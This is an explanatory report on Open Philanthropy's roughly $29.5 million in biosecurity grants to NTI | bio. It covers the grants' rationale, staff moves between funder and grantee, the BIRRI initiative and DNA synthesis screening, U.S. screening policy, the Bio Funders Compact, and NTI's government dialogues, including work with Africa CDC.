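# Open Philanthropy's funding of NTI | bio and the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative

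## What did Open Philanthropy pay for at NTI | bio, and why?

NTI | bio is the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that works to reduce the dangers from nuclear, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Former U.S. senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001. Its work included biology from the first year, but the program expanded after 2017, when Open Philanthropy became a major funder. Between February 2017 and 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended eight biosecurity grants to NTI, totaling about $29.5 million.

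In an interview that NTI (2026) published in August, Jake Jordan, the current head of NTI | bio, described its work as bringing together the people who build biotechnology and the people who govern it, testing promising ideas, and writing guidance that others can use. NTI | bio has no laboratory and no legal powers.

Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff study causes and recommend where donors' money should go, and most of that money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In biology, it focuses mainly on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), the risks of natural, accidental or deliberate biological events large enough to do lasting damage to the world as a whole. Public health agencies usually plan for much smaller events, and a regional epidemic can kill thousands of people without coming close to that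 scale.

The terms "dual-use research" and "norm" also come up throughout the grants. Dual-use research is legitimate life-science research whose results could also help someone cause harm. For example, an experiment on what makes a virus spread more easily may help both vaccine designers and attackers. A norm is a shared expectation that people follow without a law compelling them. Much of NTI | bio's planned work aimed to strengthen norms around dual-use research, because laws on it are patchy and differ from country to country.

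### The eight grants

The "investigator" in the table is the staff member who examined the proposal for Open Philanthropy.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | not given | Planning the Global Health Security (GHS) Index | not given |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 | 3 years | Biosecurity program | Jaime Yassif |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 | 2 years | Creating the GHS Index | Jaime Yassif |
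| November 2018 | $1,904,942 | 3 years | Projects to reduce GCBRs | Claire Zabel |
| February 2020 | $8,000,000 | 3 years | Biosecurity program | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | not given | COVID-19 work | Jacob Trefethen and Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| December 2021 | $1,250,000 | 2 years | Work to reduce GCBRs | not given |
| 2023 | $7,831,500 | 3 years | Work to reduce GCBRs | not given |
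| **Total** | **$29,520,074** | | | |

About $4 million of this went to the GHS Index, a public scoring of countries' capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The other $25.5 million supported the biosecurity program as a whole or particular projects within it. More than half of the total came from two awards, made in February 2020 and 2023.

The $8 million figure for the February 2020 grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in August 2020 and again in January 2021, and Good Ventures lists the same grant at $7,000,045, which would lower the total to $28,520,119. Payment data fit $8 million better. *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, a Grantable profile compiled from U.S. tax filings, reports that NTI received $17,591,250 between 2020 and 2023 from Good Ventures and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that pays out grants on donors' advice. If the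 February 2020 award was $8 million, the four grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in those years add up to $17,581,500. That is within $10,000 of the payments, though either payer could have given NTI money for something else.

The same filings show that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid NTI exactly $7,831,500 in 2023, which confirms the year of the latest award. The month is less certain, but the award had probably not become public by June 18 of that year, when Joshi (2023) wrote in *SoGive rates Open-Phil-funded charity NTI “too rich”*, a critique posted on the EA Forum, that Open Philanthropy might still make another grant.

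The 2023 grant's three-year term ends in 2026, and there is no sign yet of a successor. Open Philanthropy lists roughly two dozen biosecurity grants from about 2023 to 2025, several of them for more than $4 million, but none to NTI. Grantable also shows no 2024 payment to NTI from Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Neither gap is strong evidence that funding has stopped, because the 2023 grant was still running and tax filings appear late. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, remains active in biosecurity and in 2026 invited proposals, due by May 11, for preventing engineered biological threats and improving the response to them.

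### The reasoning in October 2017

Open Philanthropy published detailed reasons for two of the eight grants, both from 2017. *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Planning Grant for Global Health Security Index* covers only the index. *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, the write-up of the $6 million award, makes the case for the biosecurity program as a whole. The budget for that award included about $2.65 million for direct project costs, about $2.1 million for staff time and about $500,000 for overhead. The remaining $750,000 had no assigned use, so NTI could spend it on ideas that came up during the three years.

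NTI planned biosecurity work in China, a project on international norms for dual-use research, and a search for new ideas in biosurveillance, the monitoring of populations and environments for signs of an outbreak. Open Philanthropy did not set an amount for each, and it was funding the program and the person in charge of it more than specific projects.

One reason Open Philanthropy gave was NTI's record in nuclear security and arms control, especially its ability to make progress with foreign governments on difficult security questions. Success with nuclear materials is only partial evidence about biology, because uranium and plutonium are scarce and inspectors can account for them, while pathogens reproduce and thousands of ordinary laboratories handle them. But NTI's contacts and standing, which get officials from rival countries to meet, could plausibly carry over.

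Another reason was Elizabeth (Beth) Cameron, who had joined NTI in March 2017 to lead the biosecurity program after running global health security and biodefense on the White House National Security Council staff. Open Philanthropy expressed particular confidence in her knowledge and experience. She stayed for the full three years of the grant but left within the first year of the $8 million award made in February 2020.

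The last reason was more tentative. Open Philanthropy wrote that NTI "appears open" to work on preventing global catastrophes, and NTI had long dealt with deliberate attacks that could kill very large numbers of people. But Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to focus as much on the worst cases as it did. It predicted only a "moderate level of engagement" with catastrophic risk during the grant, and some results relevant to it. By that forecast, part of the $6 million would pay for more ordinary biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy accepted this because it considered biosecurity neglected and wanted to support credible organizations that shared some of its priorities.

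Open Philanthropy's main doubt was that hiring or projects might run late, because NTI had ambitious plans and too few people to carry them out. NTI did hire fairly quickly. Hayley Severance came from the Pentagon as a senior program officer in May 2018, according to NTI, and later became deputy vice president. Jordan also joined in 2018, to launch and lead the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI), the program's main effort on norms. Yassif joined in 2019.

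### What the later write-ups leave out

After 2017, Open Philanthropy explained each grant in only a few sentences. Its stated aims for the $1.9 million award of November 2018 included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and reducing biological threats from states through international dialogues. For the $8 million award, Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would help NTI reduce GCBRs, enhance biosecurity and advance pandemic preparedness, which is close to a description of the whole program. It gave no budget, made no argument for the grant, stated no doubts and did not explain the two changes to the amount.

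Open Philanthropy was a little more specific about the smaller grant of May 2020. *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (May 2020)* mentions COVID Local, an online tool for local decision-makers, and advocacy for preparedness in low-income countries, but NTI could also use the grant for other pandemic work. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy described NTI's work as pressing governments to take biological risks seriously, opposing the development of biological weapons, and finding ways to detect and limit catastrophic events. Its two-sentence description of the 2023 grant, the second largest, lists safeguards on gene synthesis (the manufacture of made-to-order DNA), a stronger international regime against biological weapons, and building the field.

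These short texts show a change of emphasis. In 2017 Open Philanthropy hoped for moderate attention to catastrophic risk. From November 2018 on, reducing GCBRs was a stated purpose of every grant except the COVID-19 one. Perhaps NTI had adopted Open Philanthropy's priorities, or perhaps Open Philanthropy had become more selective about what it funded. NTI also hired Open Philanthropy's own specialist in the subject, which probably contributed to the change.

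The thin public record matters most for the 2020 and 2023 awards, which total $15.8 million. It shows their general purpose, but not what Open Philanthropy thought the earlier grants had achieved or whether it had considered giving less. Open Philanthropy did publish its reasons for giving NTI $6 million in 2017.

### Did NTI need the money?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy judged that NTI was unlikely to find substantial general support for its biosecurity program elsewhere, though it expected other donors to pay for individual projects. Joshi's critique, written for the charity evaluator SoGive, objects to the size of NTI's reserves. NTI held about $85 million in net assets at the end of 2021 and spent around $20 million a year, enough to run for more than four years without income. SoGive's usual limit is 18 months of spending, not counting money that a charity has earmarked, even loosely, for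 some plan. Joshi reported that NTI described the reserve as a backup in case fundraising fell short, and that it declined to share any plan for spending it down. He advised donors to give elsewhere and to tell NTI why.

NTI replied in the comments that the piece contained many factual errors, but didn't name any. It also argued that existential threats last for generations, and that an organization with a healthy balance sheet is better placed to work on them than a small one living from grant to grant. This is a fair point about stability, but it doesn't explain why NTI should hold four years of reserves rather than two.

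The reserve has since shrunk. According to tax data on Impala, a site that profiles nonprofits, NTI had net assets of $76.4 million after a year in which it spent $26.1 million and ran a $6.4 million deficit. That would cover a little under three years of spending, still about double SoGive's limit.

NTI's accounts weaken any claim that the biosecurity work would have been impossible without Open Philanthropy, since NTI's board could have paid for some of it had it ranked biology high enough. But they don't show that the grants were wasted. Joshi examined the accounts of the whole organization, while Open Philanthropy funded one program that had trouble attracting general support, and NTI cannot simply move a grant restricted to biosecurity into a reserve for nuclear work.

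### Who ran the program

Cameron led NTI | bio from March 2017 until January 2021, when the incoming Biden administration hired her. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing*, by NTI's two top executives, said she would rebuild the National Security Council's Office of Global Health Security and Biodefense. She left that post in spring 2022, according to The Hill's *Top health official to depart White House*.

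Margaret Hamburg took over as interim vice president at NTI in February 2021. NTI said at the time that she had been the founding head of its biological program in 2001, before she became commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, and that she was on NTI's board when Cameron left.

Yassif, previously senior director and lead scientist, was the next permanent head. According to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, she took charge of the program's work on GCBRs, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. She stepped down at the end of 2025 and then advised the team as a consultant. NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, a profile in its list of former staff, lists her affiliation as Technology Governance Solutions, LLC, but doesn't give a reason for her departure.

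Jordan returned as vice president in March 2026. He had left in 2020 to oversee contracts supporting DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. When NTI announced his appointment, it did not mention an interim head for the roughly two months after Yassif left.

### From funder to grantee

Before joining NTI, Yassif was Open Philanthropy's first program officer for biosecurity. She investigated the $6 million grant of October 2017, and the grant write-up explicitly relies on her opinion that NTI was one of the most influential and effective groups in its field. She met Cameron and NTI's executive vice president, Deborah Rosenblum, several times and commented on the draft budget. In July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.6 million for the GHS Index, and Yassif was again the investigator. The two grants total $9,556,773, nearly a quarter of the roughly $40 million in biosecurity grants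 that NTI credits her with managing.

Four months after the second of these, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.9 million. NTI announced the award and Yassif's hiring in the same notice, which said she would join as a senior fellow "to implement new projects funded by this grant."

This raises two worries about conflicts of interest. A program officer who hopes to work for a grantee has a motive to fund it generously. Once she works there, her old colleagues may find it hard to judge her work impartially or turn down her next proposal.

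On the first worry, the timing of the July 2018 grant looks the most awkward, because a senior appointment with a three-year project built around it can easily take some months to arrange. But that grant was also the least likely to be a favor, because it continued a project that Open Philanthropy had already backed in February 2017 and that NTI was to carry out with two partner institutions. The October 2017 award came more than a year before the move. Neither organization's account of the grants gives the date when Yassif and NTI first discussed a job, so the question remains open.

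On the second, Open Philanthropy took one sensible precaution by having Claire Zabel, not Yassif, investigate the November 2018 grant. That is what one would expect if Yassif had stepped aside, but Open Philanthropy did not mention her at all. A reader of the grant page alone would not know that the funder's departing biosecurity officer was going to carry out the work. NTI, the grant recipient, did advertise the connection.

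The 2017 write-up also has a smaller omission. Open Philanthropy cited Yassif's high opinion of NTI without mentioning that, according to NTI, she had worked there earlier in her career. The job may have been brief and long finished, but Open Philanthropy could have mentioned it in one sentence. NTI staff also reviewed most of these write-ups before publication, which helps with accuracy but means that the write-ups are not independent assessments.

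There is a good case for Yassif's move itself. In 2018, few people combined a doctorate in biophysics, experience of threat reduction at the Pentagon and a serious interest in GCBRs. Open Philanthropy's stated concerns about NTI were that it might struggle to hire and would give catastrophic risk only moderate attention, and Yassif's arrival helped with both. Cameron and Jordan also moved back and forth between NTI and government work. A rule against such moves would leave a small field with even fewer people able to run its programs.

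But a small field also has few people who can check the work from outside. By the time of the later grants, NTI's biosecurity staff included the person who had built Open Philanthropy's biosecurity portfolio, and Open Philanthropy was publishing much less about its reasons for giving. Nothing suggests that one caused the other, but together they mean that the grant pages offer little independent evidence that the money was well spent.

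## What did the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative try to change, and what came of it?

BIRRI grew out of a worry that biotechnology was changing faster than governments could oversee it. *Biosecurity Innovation & Risk Reduction Initiative*, the NTI brochure that set out the plan, reported that only a handful of countries had laws or regulations on dual-use research. Existing national policies were often voluntary, and some left out private companies. According to a companion NTI paper, many countries controlled dangerous pathogens but gave no guidance on judging the risks of a particular experiment.

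NTI therefore turned to people outside government who can stop or slow research. Funders can reject proposals, journals can reject papers, insurers can charge careless laboratories more, and companies can refuse to ship orders. BIRRI's members committed to a norm of assessing and reducing risks before anyone funds, develops or spreads a new technology. If that norm were widely adopted, researchers would have to answer questions about risk several times, even in countries with no law on the subject.

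The weak point is that a careful funder or supplier pays for the reviews and may lose business, while everyone shares the benefit. NTI recognized this, and three of its five original proposals were meant to reward care with money or reputation.

### The launch and the five proposals

NTI launched BIRRI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on October 29, 2018. It had prepared for the launch at a June meeting with the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, and the World Economic Forum. According to NTI, the participants worked in genomics, virology, microbiology, security, bioethics, research funding and science publishing, and the World Health Organization took part. NTI credited Open Philanthropy with making the effort possible. The October 2017 grant probably funded the launch, because the November 2018 award came after it.

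NTI's brochure lists 32 members, including the head of the World Health Organization, the editor-in-chief of *Nature* and scientists from China, Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan. They took part in a personal capacity or for one of four advising organizations, so their participation did not commit their employers. Nobody on the list came from an insurer, an investment firm or a DNA manufacturer, although three of the five proposals depended on such companies.

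| Proposal in 2018 | What came of it |
|---|---|
| A universal platform against illicit gene synthesis | The Common Mechanism, and IBBIS to look after it |
| Standards for funders, grantees and publishers | The Bio Funders Compact of 2024, which covers funders only |
| A seal of approval for good practice | A pilot project for DNA providers, with no sign of a seal in use |
| Financial incentives for investors | No public result |
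| Insurance incentives | No public result |

NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative Launch* also listed topics for later work, including common rules for publishing risky results and global oversight of research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

NTI set up a working group for each of the five proposals in 2019. Its page for the initiative lists later reports, meetings and projects, but none on insurance or on incentives for investors. The insurance idea appeared once more, in a 2020 report on DNA synthesis, which suggested that insurers could take account of screening in their policies. Part of the investment proposal may have ended up in the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI later addressed to investors as well as funders, although the Compact gives investors duties and no financial reward.

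### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Since 2009, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, has had a common procedure for its members to screen both orders and customers. The U.S. government published similar voluntary guidance in 2010. Neither bound companies outside the group, and nobody knew much about how those companies handled screening.

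BIRRI's working group on screening DNA orders had 27 members, who came from companies such as Twist Bioscience in the United States and BGI in China, as well as from universities and policy institutes. The World Economic Forum's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* (2020), written with NTI, presented the group's findings. The group's main concern was that screening took up a growing share of each company's costs, because DNA was getting cheaper to make while checking an order still took computing power and expert staff. This was hardest on small suppliers and gave new ones a reason to skip screening.

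The group recommended a shared screening tool, cheap and easy enough for any supplier to use. It wanted to set up a technical consortium by early 2020, get the tool to all suppliers by 2021, and have a permanent international body oversee the work. It also wanted the tool built into benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The group acknowledged that these measures would probably do little against governments and other attackers with plenty of money or training, but hoped they would reduce accidents and misuse by the much larger number of people gaining access to the technology.

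NTI set up the consortium later in 2020, but the tool took much longer than planned. In June 2024 Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, described it as still in testing, with a public release due that year. Yassif was one of the co-authors. The result, the Common Mechanism, sorts an order in several steps:

1. The software compares the order with a database of sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. The database uses only public information and covers only pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. A match to a regulated toxin always raises a flag.
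2. It then searches public DNA and protein data for the organism with the closest match. If that organism is a regulated virus, the software flags the order.
3. If the closest match is a regulated organism of another kind, such as a bacterium, the software checks whether the gene has a known harmless function, such as keeping an ordinary cell alive. It clears those genes and flags the ones known to help cause disease.

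Some genes from regulated bacteria fit neither description. The software leaves those to the supplier, who can investigate or let them through. Wheeler and colleagues expected orders for such genes to be a very small fraction of the total. Many flagged orders come from scientists with good reasons to study a pathogen, so the supplier still has to look at the customer and decide whether to fill the order.

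The software is free and open source. A company can run it on its own computers, which matters commercially because customers' sequences are often trade secrets that suppliers have promised not to share. The trade-off for this openness is a narrow baseline. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledged that it covers only a fraction of the sequences someone could misuse, because they limited it to those on which there was already some international agreement.

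### Is a database the right foundation?

The 2020 plan relied on a shared database of dangerous sequences. Soon after the report came out, a specialist in screening objected that a list of dangerous genes leaves out the ordinary genes of dangerous organisms. Few scientists need a pathogen's version of a gene that harmless organisms also have, so an unknown customer who orders one deserves a closer look. A list also needs constant upkeep, because someone has to decide for each pathogen how close a match must be, and a very good list would be useful to a hostile government. A shared database also does little to reduce the largest expense in screening, which is the time of highly paid staff who follow up flagged orders.

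The Common Mechanism, as built, addresses part of this criticism. Its second step looks for the nearest match among all public sequences, as the critic preferred, and its database contains little that an attacker could not find elsewhere. Fewer false alarms should also save some staff time. But the third step clears orders for ordinary bacterial genes, which the critic considered suspicious. Wheeler and colleagues reasoned that such genes pose no risk of misuse and need no export license. That seems a sensible choice for a tool meant to persuade companies that don't screen at all to start, since each extra alert is another reason not to. But it makes customer checks more important, and the Common Mechanism did not yet include them in 2024.

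Some evidence suggests that screening tools can now detect known threats reliably. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. government's measurement agency, sent blinded test sequences to the developers of several tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and had an accuracy above 97%. The test covered only baseline screening, but at that level, getting companies to use a tool now looks like a bigger problem than building one.

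### IBBIS and the number of companies that screen

The Common Mechanism needed an owner that foreign companies and governments would trust. The U.S. government had paid for other screening tools, but Wheeler and colleagues pointed out that export controls and the tools' ties to defense and intelligence agencies made them hard to share or trust abroad. The IGSC had no full-time employees. NTI therefore created IBBIS as an independent organization in Geneva and named Piers Millett, one of BIRRI's original members, as its founding executive director. IBBIS launched in February 2024 and took over the software and the consortium. According to NTI, the UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy had already included IBBIS among the nongovernmental bodies with which Britain would work closely.

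Adoption is harder to measure. Wheeler and colleagues gave no number of users for the software, which was still in testing. They wrote that companies would need further incentives to screen, particularly outside the United States. They also reported that IGSC members represented most of the world market. The share of companies that screen is probably lower than their share of sales, because the firms that don't screen are likely to be small.

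The clearest recent benchmark is a target that Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, has yet to reach. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that the fund wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Alexanian spent several years building and promoting the Common Mechanism before she joined Sentinel in November 2026. The three also wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. The 2020 working group had wanted screening supplied to the makers of those machines by 2021.

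### The seal of approval

As NTI first described the seal, suppliers, journals and funders would award it to careful researchers, who might then need it to obtain materials or services. By 2023 BIRRI had narrowed the idea to a seal that rewarded suppliers for screening properly. This was easier to run, because there are far fewer DNA companies than researchers and their conduct is easier to test, but it gave up the original aim of rewarding scientists who avoid excessive risks.

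In 2024 Wheeler and colleagues still described the seal as something IBBIS would be well placed to develop. At BIRRI's 2025 meeting, participants asked for third parties to recognize companies that follow good practice, which suggests no seal was yet in use.

### The Bio Funders Compact

NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development, launched the Compact in June 2024. It was the main product of the proposal on standards for funders. According to CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024), an organization that signs promises to:

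- review the biosecurity and biosafety of proposals before funding them;
- check afterwards whether the researchers it funded followed good practice;
- write its own plan for carrying out the pledge;
- make a particular person or team responsible;
- share what it learns with other funders.

The founding signatories were NTI, CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund, none of which is a government science agency. CEPI's signature probably matters most, because CEPI pays for research on epidemic pathogens and can change how that research is done. NTI and Sentinel exist to reduce biological risks and would presumably have considered those risks anyway. The Wellcome Trust, which advised BIRRI from the start and already had its own policy on dual-use research, was not a founding signatory. NTI held a second forum for funders in May 2025 and described the coalition as growing.

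In principle, the pledge is specific enough for an outsider to check. A signatory could publish its plan, name the person responsible, and report how many proposals it reviewed and how many it changed or refused. Checks on finished projects would be stronger evidence, because they would show whether researchers did what they had promised. Without such records, a list of signatories shows little more than interest in the norm. But none of the five commitments requires a signatory to publish anything, and each signatory writes its own plan.

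Unlike the 2018 proposal, the Compact doesn't cover publishers. NTI lists no equivalent for journals, even though the editor of *Nature* was a member of BIRRI.

### What about companies that decline?

A norm works on people who care what others in their field think of them. Someone planning an attack would look for a supplier who doesn't, and one may be enough. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), an advocacy group's briefing in favor of a law, quotes Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, as saying that most DNA synthesis companies are "good actors" but some are not. She may be right, but Twist has a commercial interest here, since a company that pays for screening gains when its rivals have to pay too.

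U.S. policy has moved in stages toward mandatory screening. In April 2024, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced that agencies would require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. It relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

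Severance and Jordan described the new rules in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded researchers will need certification. They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a tool that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified tool has authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

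Outside specialists welcomed the change with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford, who had served on the 2020 working group, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST had the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticized the limit of 50 nucleotides and the restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

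Private laboratories and companies are still free to buy from anyone. Severance and Jordan, who now run the program, wrote that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening, and they asked Congress to cover the whole market. This comes close to conceding the objection to voluntary norms, but the 2020 working group had already suggested that governments make screening compulsory.

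The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would do so. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 3741 on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Neither had become law by mid-November, when Severance and Jordan asked the sponsors to merge the bills and try to pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027 unless they pass before then.

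The bills have unusual support. In June 2026, a congressional commission on biotechnology reported that 69 leaders in AI and national security, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (NSCEB, 2026). Makers of synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

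It is unclear how much of this BIRRI caused. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents and companies' support for binding rules. BIRRI may have contributed to that support by bringing companies into the discussion in 2019, but they had their own reasons to want their competitors regulated. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules.

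The Common Mechanism would still be useful under a U.S. law. Small suppliers will need a cheap way to comply, and this free tool could be one if NIST verifies it. In countries that don't require screening, companies that want to screen can use it instead of buying software. Hopkins expects U.S. rules to spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers.

### The turn to artificial intelligence

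BIRRI's 2025 meeting, in Amsterdam, had a broader agenda than the launch. Besides DNA screening, NTI (2025) listed the use of AI in biology and the risk from mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Many participants wanted a global norm against creating mirror life, and they suggested that funders could help enforce it through the Bio Funders Compact. This would be a harder test of the Compact than routine reviews, because a signatory might have to refuse to fund a whole line of research.

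AI also affects BIRRI's most developed project. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that screening against lists of known threats will probably become less reliable as AI produces new designs. Monrad and colleagues are optimistic that better tools can keep up, but wrote that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

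NTI has responded by adding other safeguards. Wormuth, writing for NTI, described screening as one layer of defense and managed access, or limiting who can use a capable tool (for example, by checking users before granting access), as another. Participants in Amsterdam acknowledged that few safeguards for AI tools in biology existed. They wanted a protected setting to develop and test some, and saw the AIxBio Global Forum, an international platform on AI and biology, as a place to share the results.

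This is much the same approach as in 2018, with AI developers in the position of the DNA companies. It has the same weakness, because one developer who releases a powerful tool without restrictions can undo the caution of the others. There may also be less time to find out whether a voluntary norm is enough than there was for DNA screening, which took about 17 years to get from the industry's first common procedure to a U.S. policy with penalties.

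## What did NTI | bio do with governments and the Biological Weapons Convention?

NTI | bio worked with governments directly, mainly through the Global Biosecurity Dialogue (GBD), which began in London in 2018. According to NTI, more than 60 people attended the first meeting, including officials from foreign affairs, public health, defense, agriculture and law enforcement, as well as outside experts and staff of international organizations. Open Philanthropy and Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, funded the project.

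Inviting so many branches of government made sense because a health ministry may run the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens without thinking much about theft, while a defense ministry worries about attacks but has no say over the laboratories.

In NTI's *Global Biosecurity Dialogue*, a set of slides, the organizers complained that countries had no common, measurable goals for biosecurity and did too little together. They proposed to work as follows:

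1. Officials and regional experts identify what is holding a country or region back, such as the lack of a national policy.
2. They match each gap with a concrete action and look for donors who can help.
3. Countries write the actions into their national plans, with milestones.
4. They review their progress against the milestones every year.

NTI planned to hold the GBD once or twice a year, with sessions on policy frameworks, countries' capabilities and emerging risks. It also wanted donors involved while a country was still writing its plan, to shorten the time between finding a gap and funding the work to close it.

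None of this is binding. Officials are under pressure to act because they have to tell other governments what they have done since the last meeting, which only works if they keep coming. NTI's page on the dialogues gives no milestones or results by country, so outsiders can't check the tracking. The starting point was low, as NTI (2019) reported that fewer than 11% of 77 countries had shown the biosafety and biosecurity capabilities that the World Health Organization (WHO) looks for in its evaluations.

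### The African initiative

The African Union and its public health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), hosted the second GBD in Addis Ababa in May 2019. More than 80 senior officials from 43 countries and various organizations attended. At the opening, the African Union launched an initiative to strengthen biosafety and biosecurity across the continent. NTI called the initiative "an outcome of the NTI Global Biosecurity Dialogue," and it is the most concrete result NTI can point to.

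The launch announcement, *Africa CDC Launches Initiative to Protect Africa Against Dangerous Pathogens* (Ayodele 2019), partly supports the claim. It reports that discussions about an initiative started after the London meeting. The stronger statement, that London "led to the commitment by Africa CDC," is a quotation from Beth Cameron, who ran NTI | bio at the time. John Nkengasong, then the director of Africa CDC, also sat on NTI | bio's advisory group, so the two organizations had other opportunities to plan together. NTI probably helped start the initiative, but Africa CDC might have begun something similar without the GBD.

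After the launch, NTI ran the first two regional workshops with Africa CDC, in Johannesburg in June 2019 and in Libreville that October. According to NTI, more than 40 experts from nine countries attended the second. Africa CDC then adopted a strategy for 2021 to 2025. Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* draws on the views of 297 people from 53 of the African Union's 55 member states.

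| Part of the strategy | Position by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Regional working groups | All five running, with 100 meetings held |
| Legal framework for member states | Adopted by heads of state; seven countries had plans to turn it into national law |
| Certification of institutions that handle dangerous pathogens | Four institutions certified |
| Training | 315 people had completed the first level |
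| Africa CDC's own biosafety and biosecurity unit | 40% of the intended staff |

These are real achievements for a continent where nearly three-quarters of countries had little or no capacity in the field. But most are meetings, documents and certificates, and the evaluators warned that thin staffing and dependence on donors threatened the gains. Africa CDC has since launched a strategy for 2026 to 2030, and says it has trained and certified more than 650 people since 2022. At the launch, Talkmore Maruta of the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), a partner in the work, said the real measure was whether countries could use what they had built (Ngailo, 2026, *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy*).

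Africa CDC thanked NTI for "longstanding support," along with the Canadian government, two U.S. agencies and the World Bank. Because Africa CDC did the work, its thanks are good confirmation that NTI's role went beyond hosting the first meetings, but they don't show how large the role was. ASLM's *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats* (2025) lists only Canada, the World Bank and the African Union's members as having made the initiative possible.

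### The dialogues today and the plan for China

The GBD is now one of several dialogues. NTI's *Biosecurity Dialogues* page also describes regional work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and talks between pairs of countries. The latest GBD event it lists is from 2023, when more than 50 specialists attended working group meetings.

One of the two-country dialogues is the only public sign of the work in China that NTI planned in 2017 with Open Philanthropy's money. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association bring together American and Chinese experts for "Track II" talks, which are unofficial and commit neither government, on laboratory safety, dual-use research and threats from new technology. NTI doesn't say whether these talks grew out of the 2017 plan, and neither NTI nor Open Philanthropy has published an account of what the plan achieved.

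The case for such a channel may be stronger now than in 2017. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Nathan Paxton, a senior director at NTI | bio, argued that competition over AI could lead China to misread American intentions. If the United States tried to keep powerful AI to itself, Chinese leaders might see a threat, and their suspicion could extend to biological weapons. Private conversations between experts can correct some misreadings if their governments listen to them. But these talks are hard for outsiders to judge because they are private, which is also why participants speak freely.

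### A treaty with no way to check compliance

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no formal way to verify that its members comply. In the 1990s, members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, but the talks stopped in 2001. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades, nevertheless gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

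Inspectors would also struggle to tell a weapons program from a vaccine program, because the equipment and organisms may look much the same and the main difference is what the government intends.

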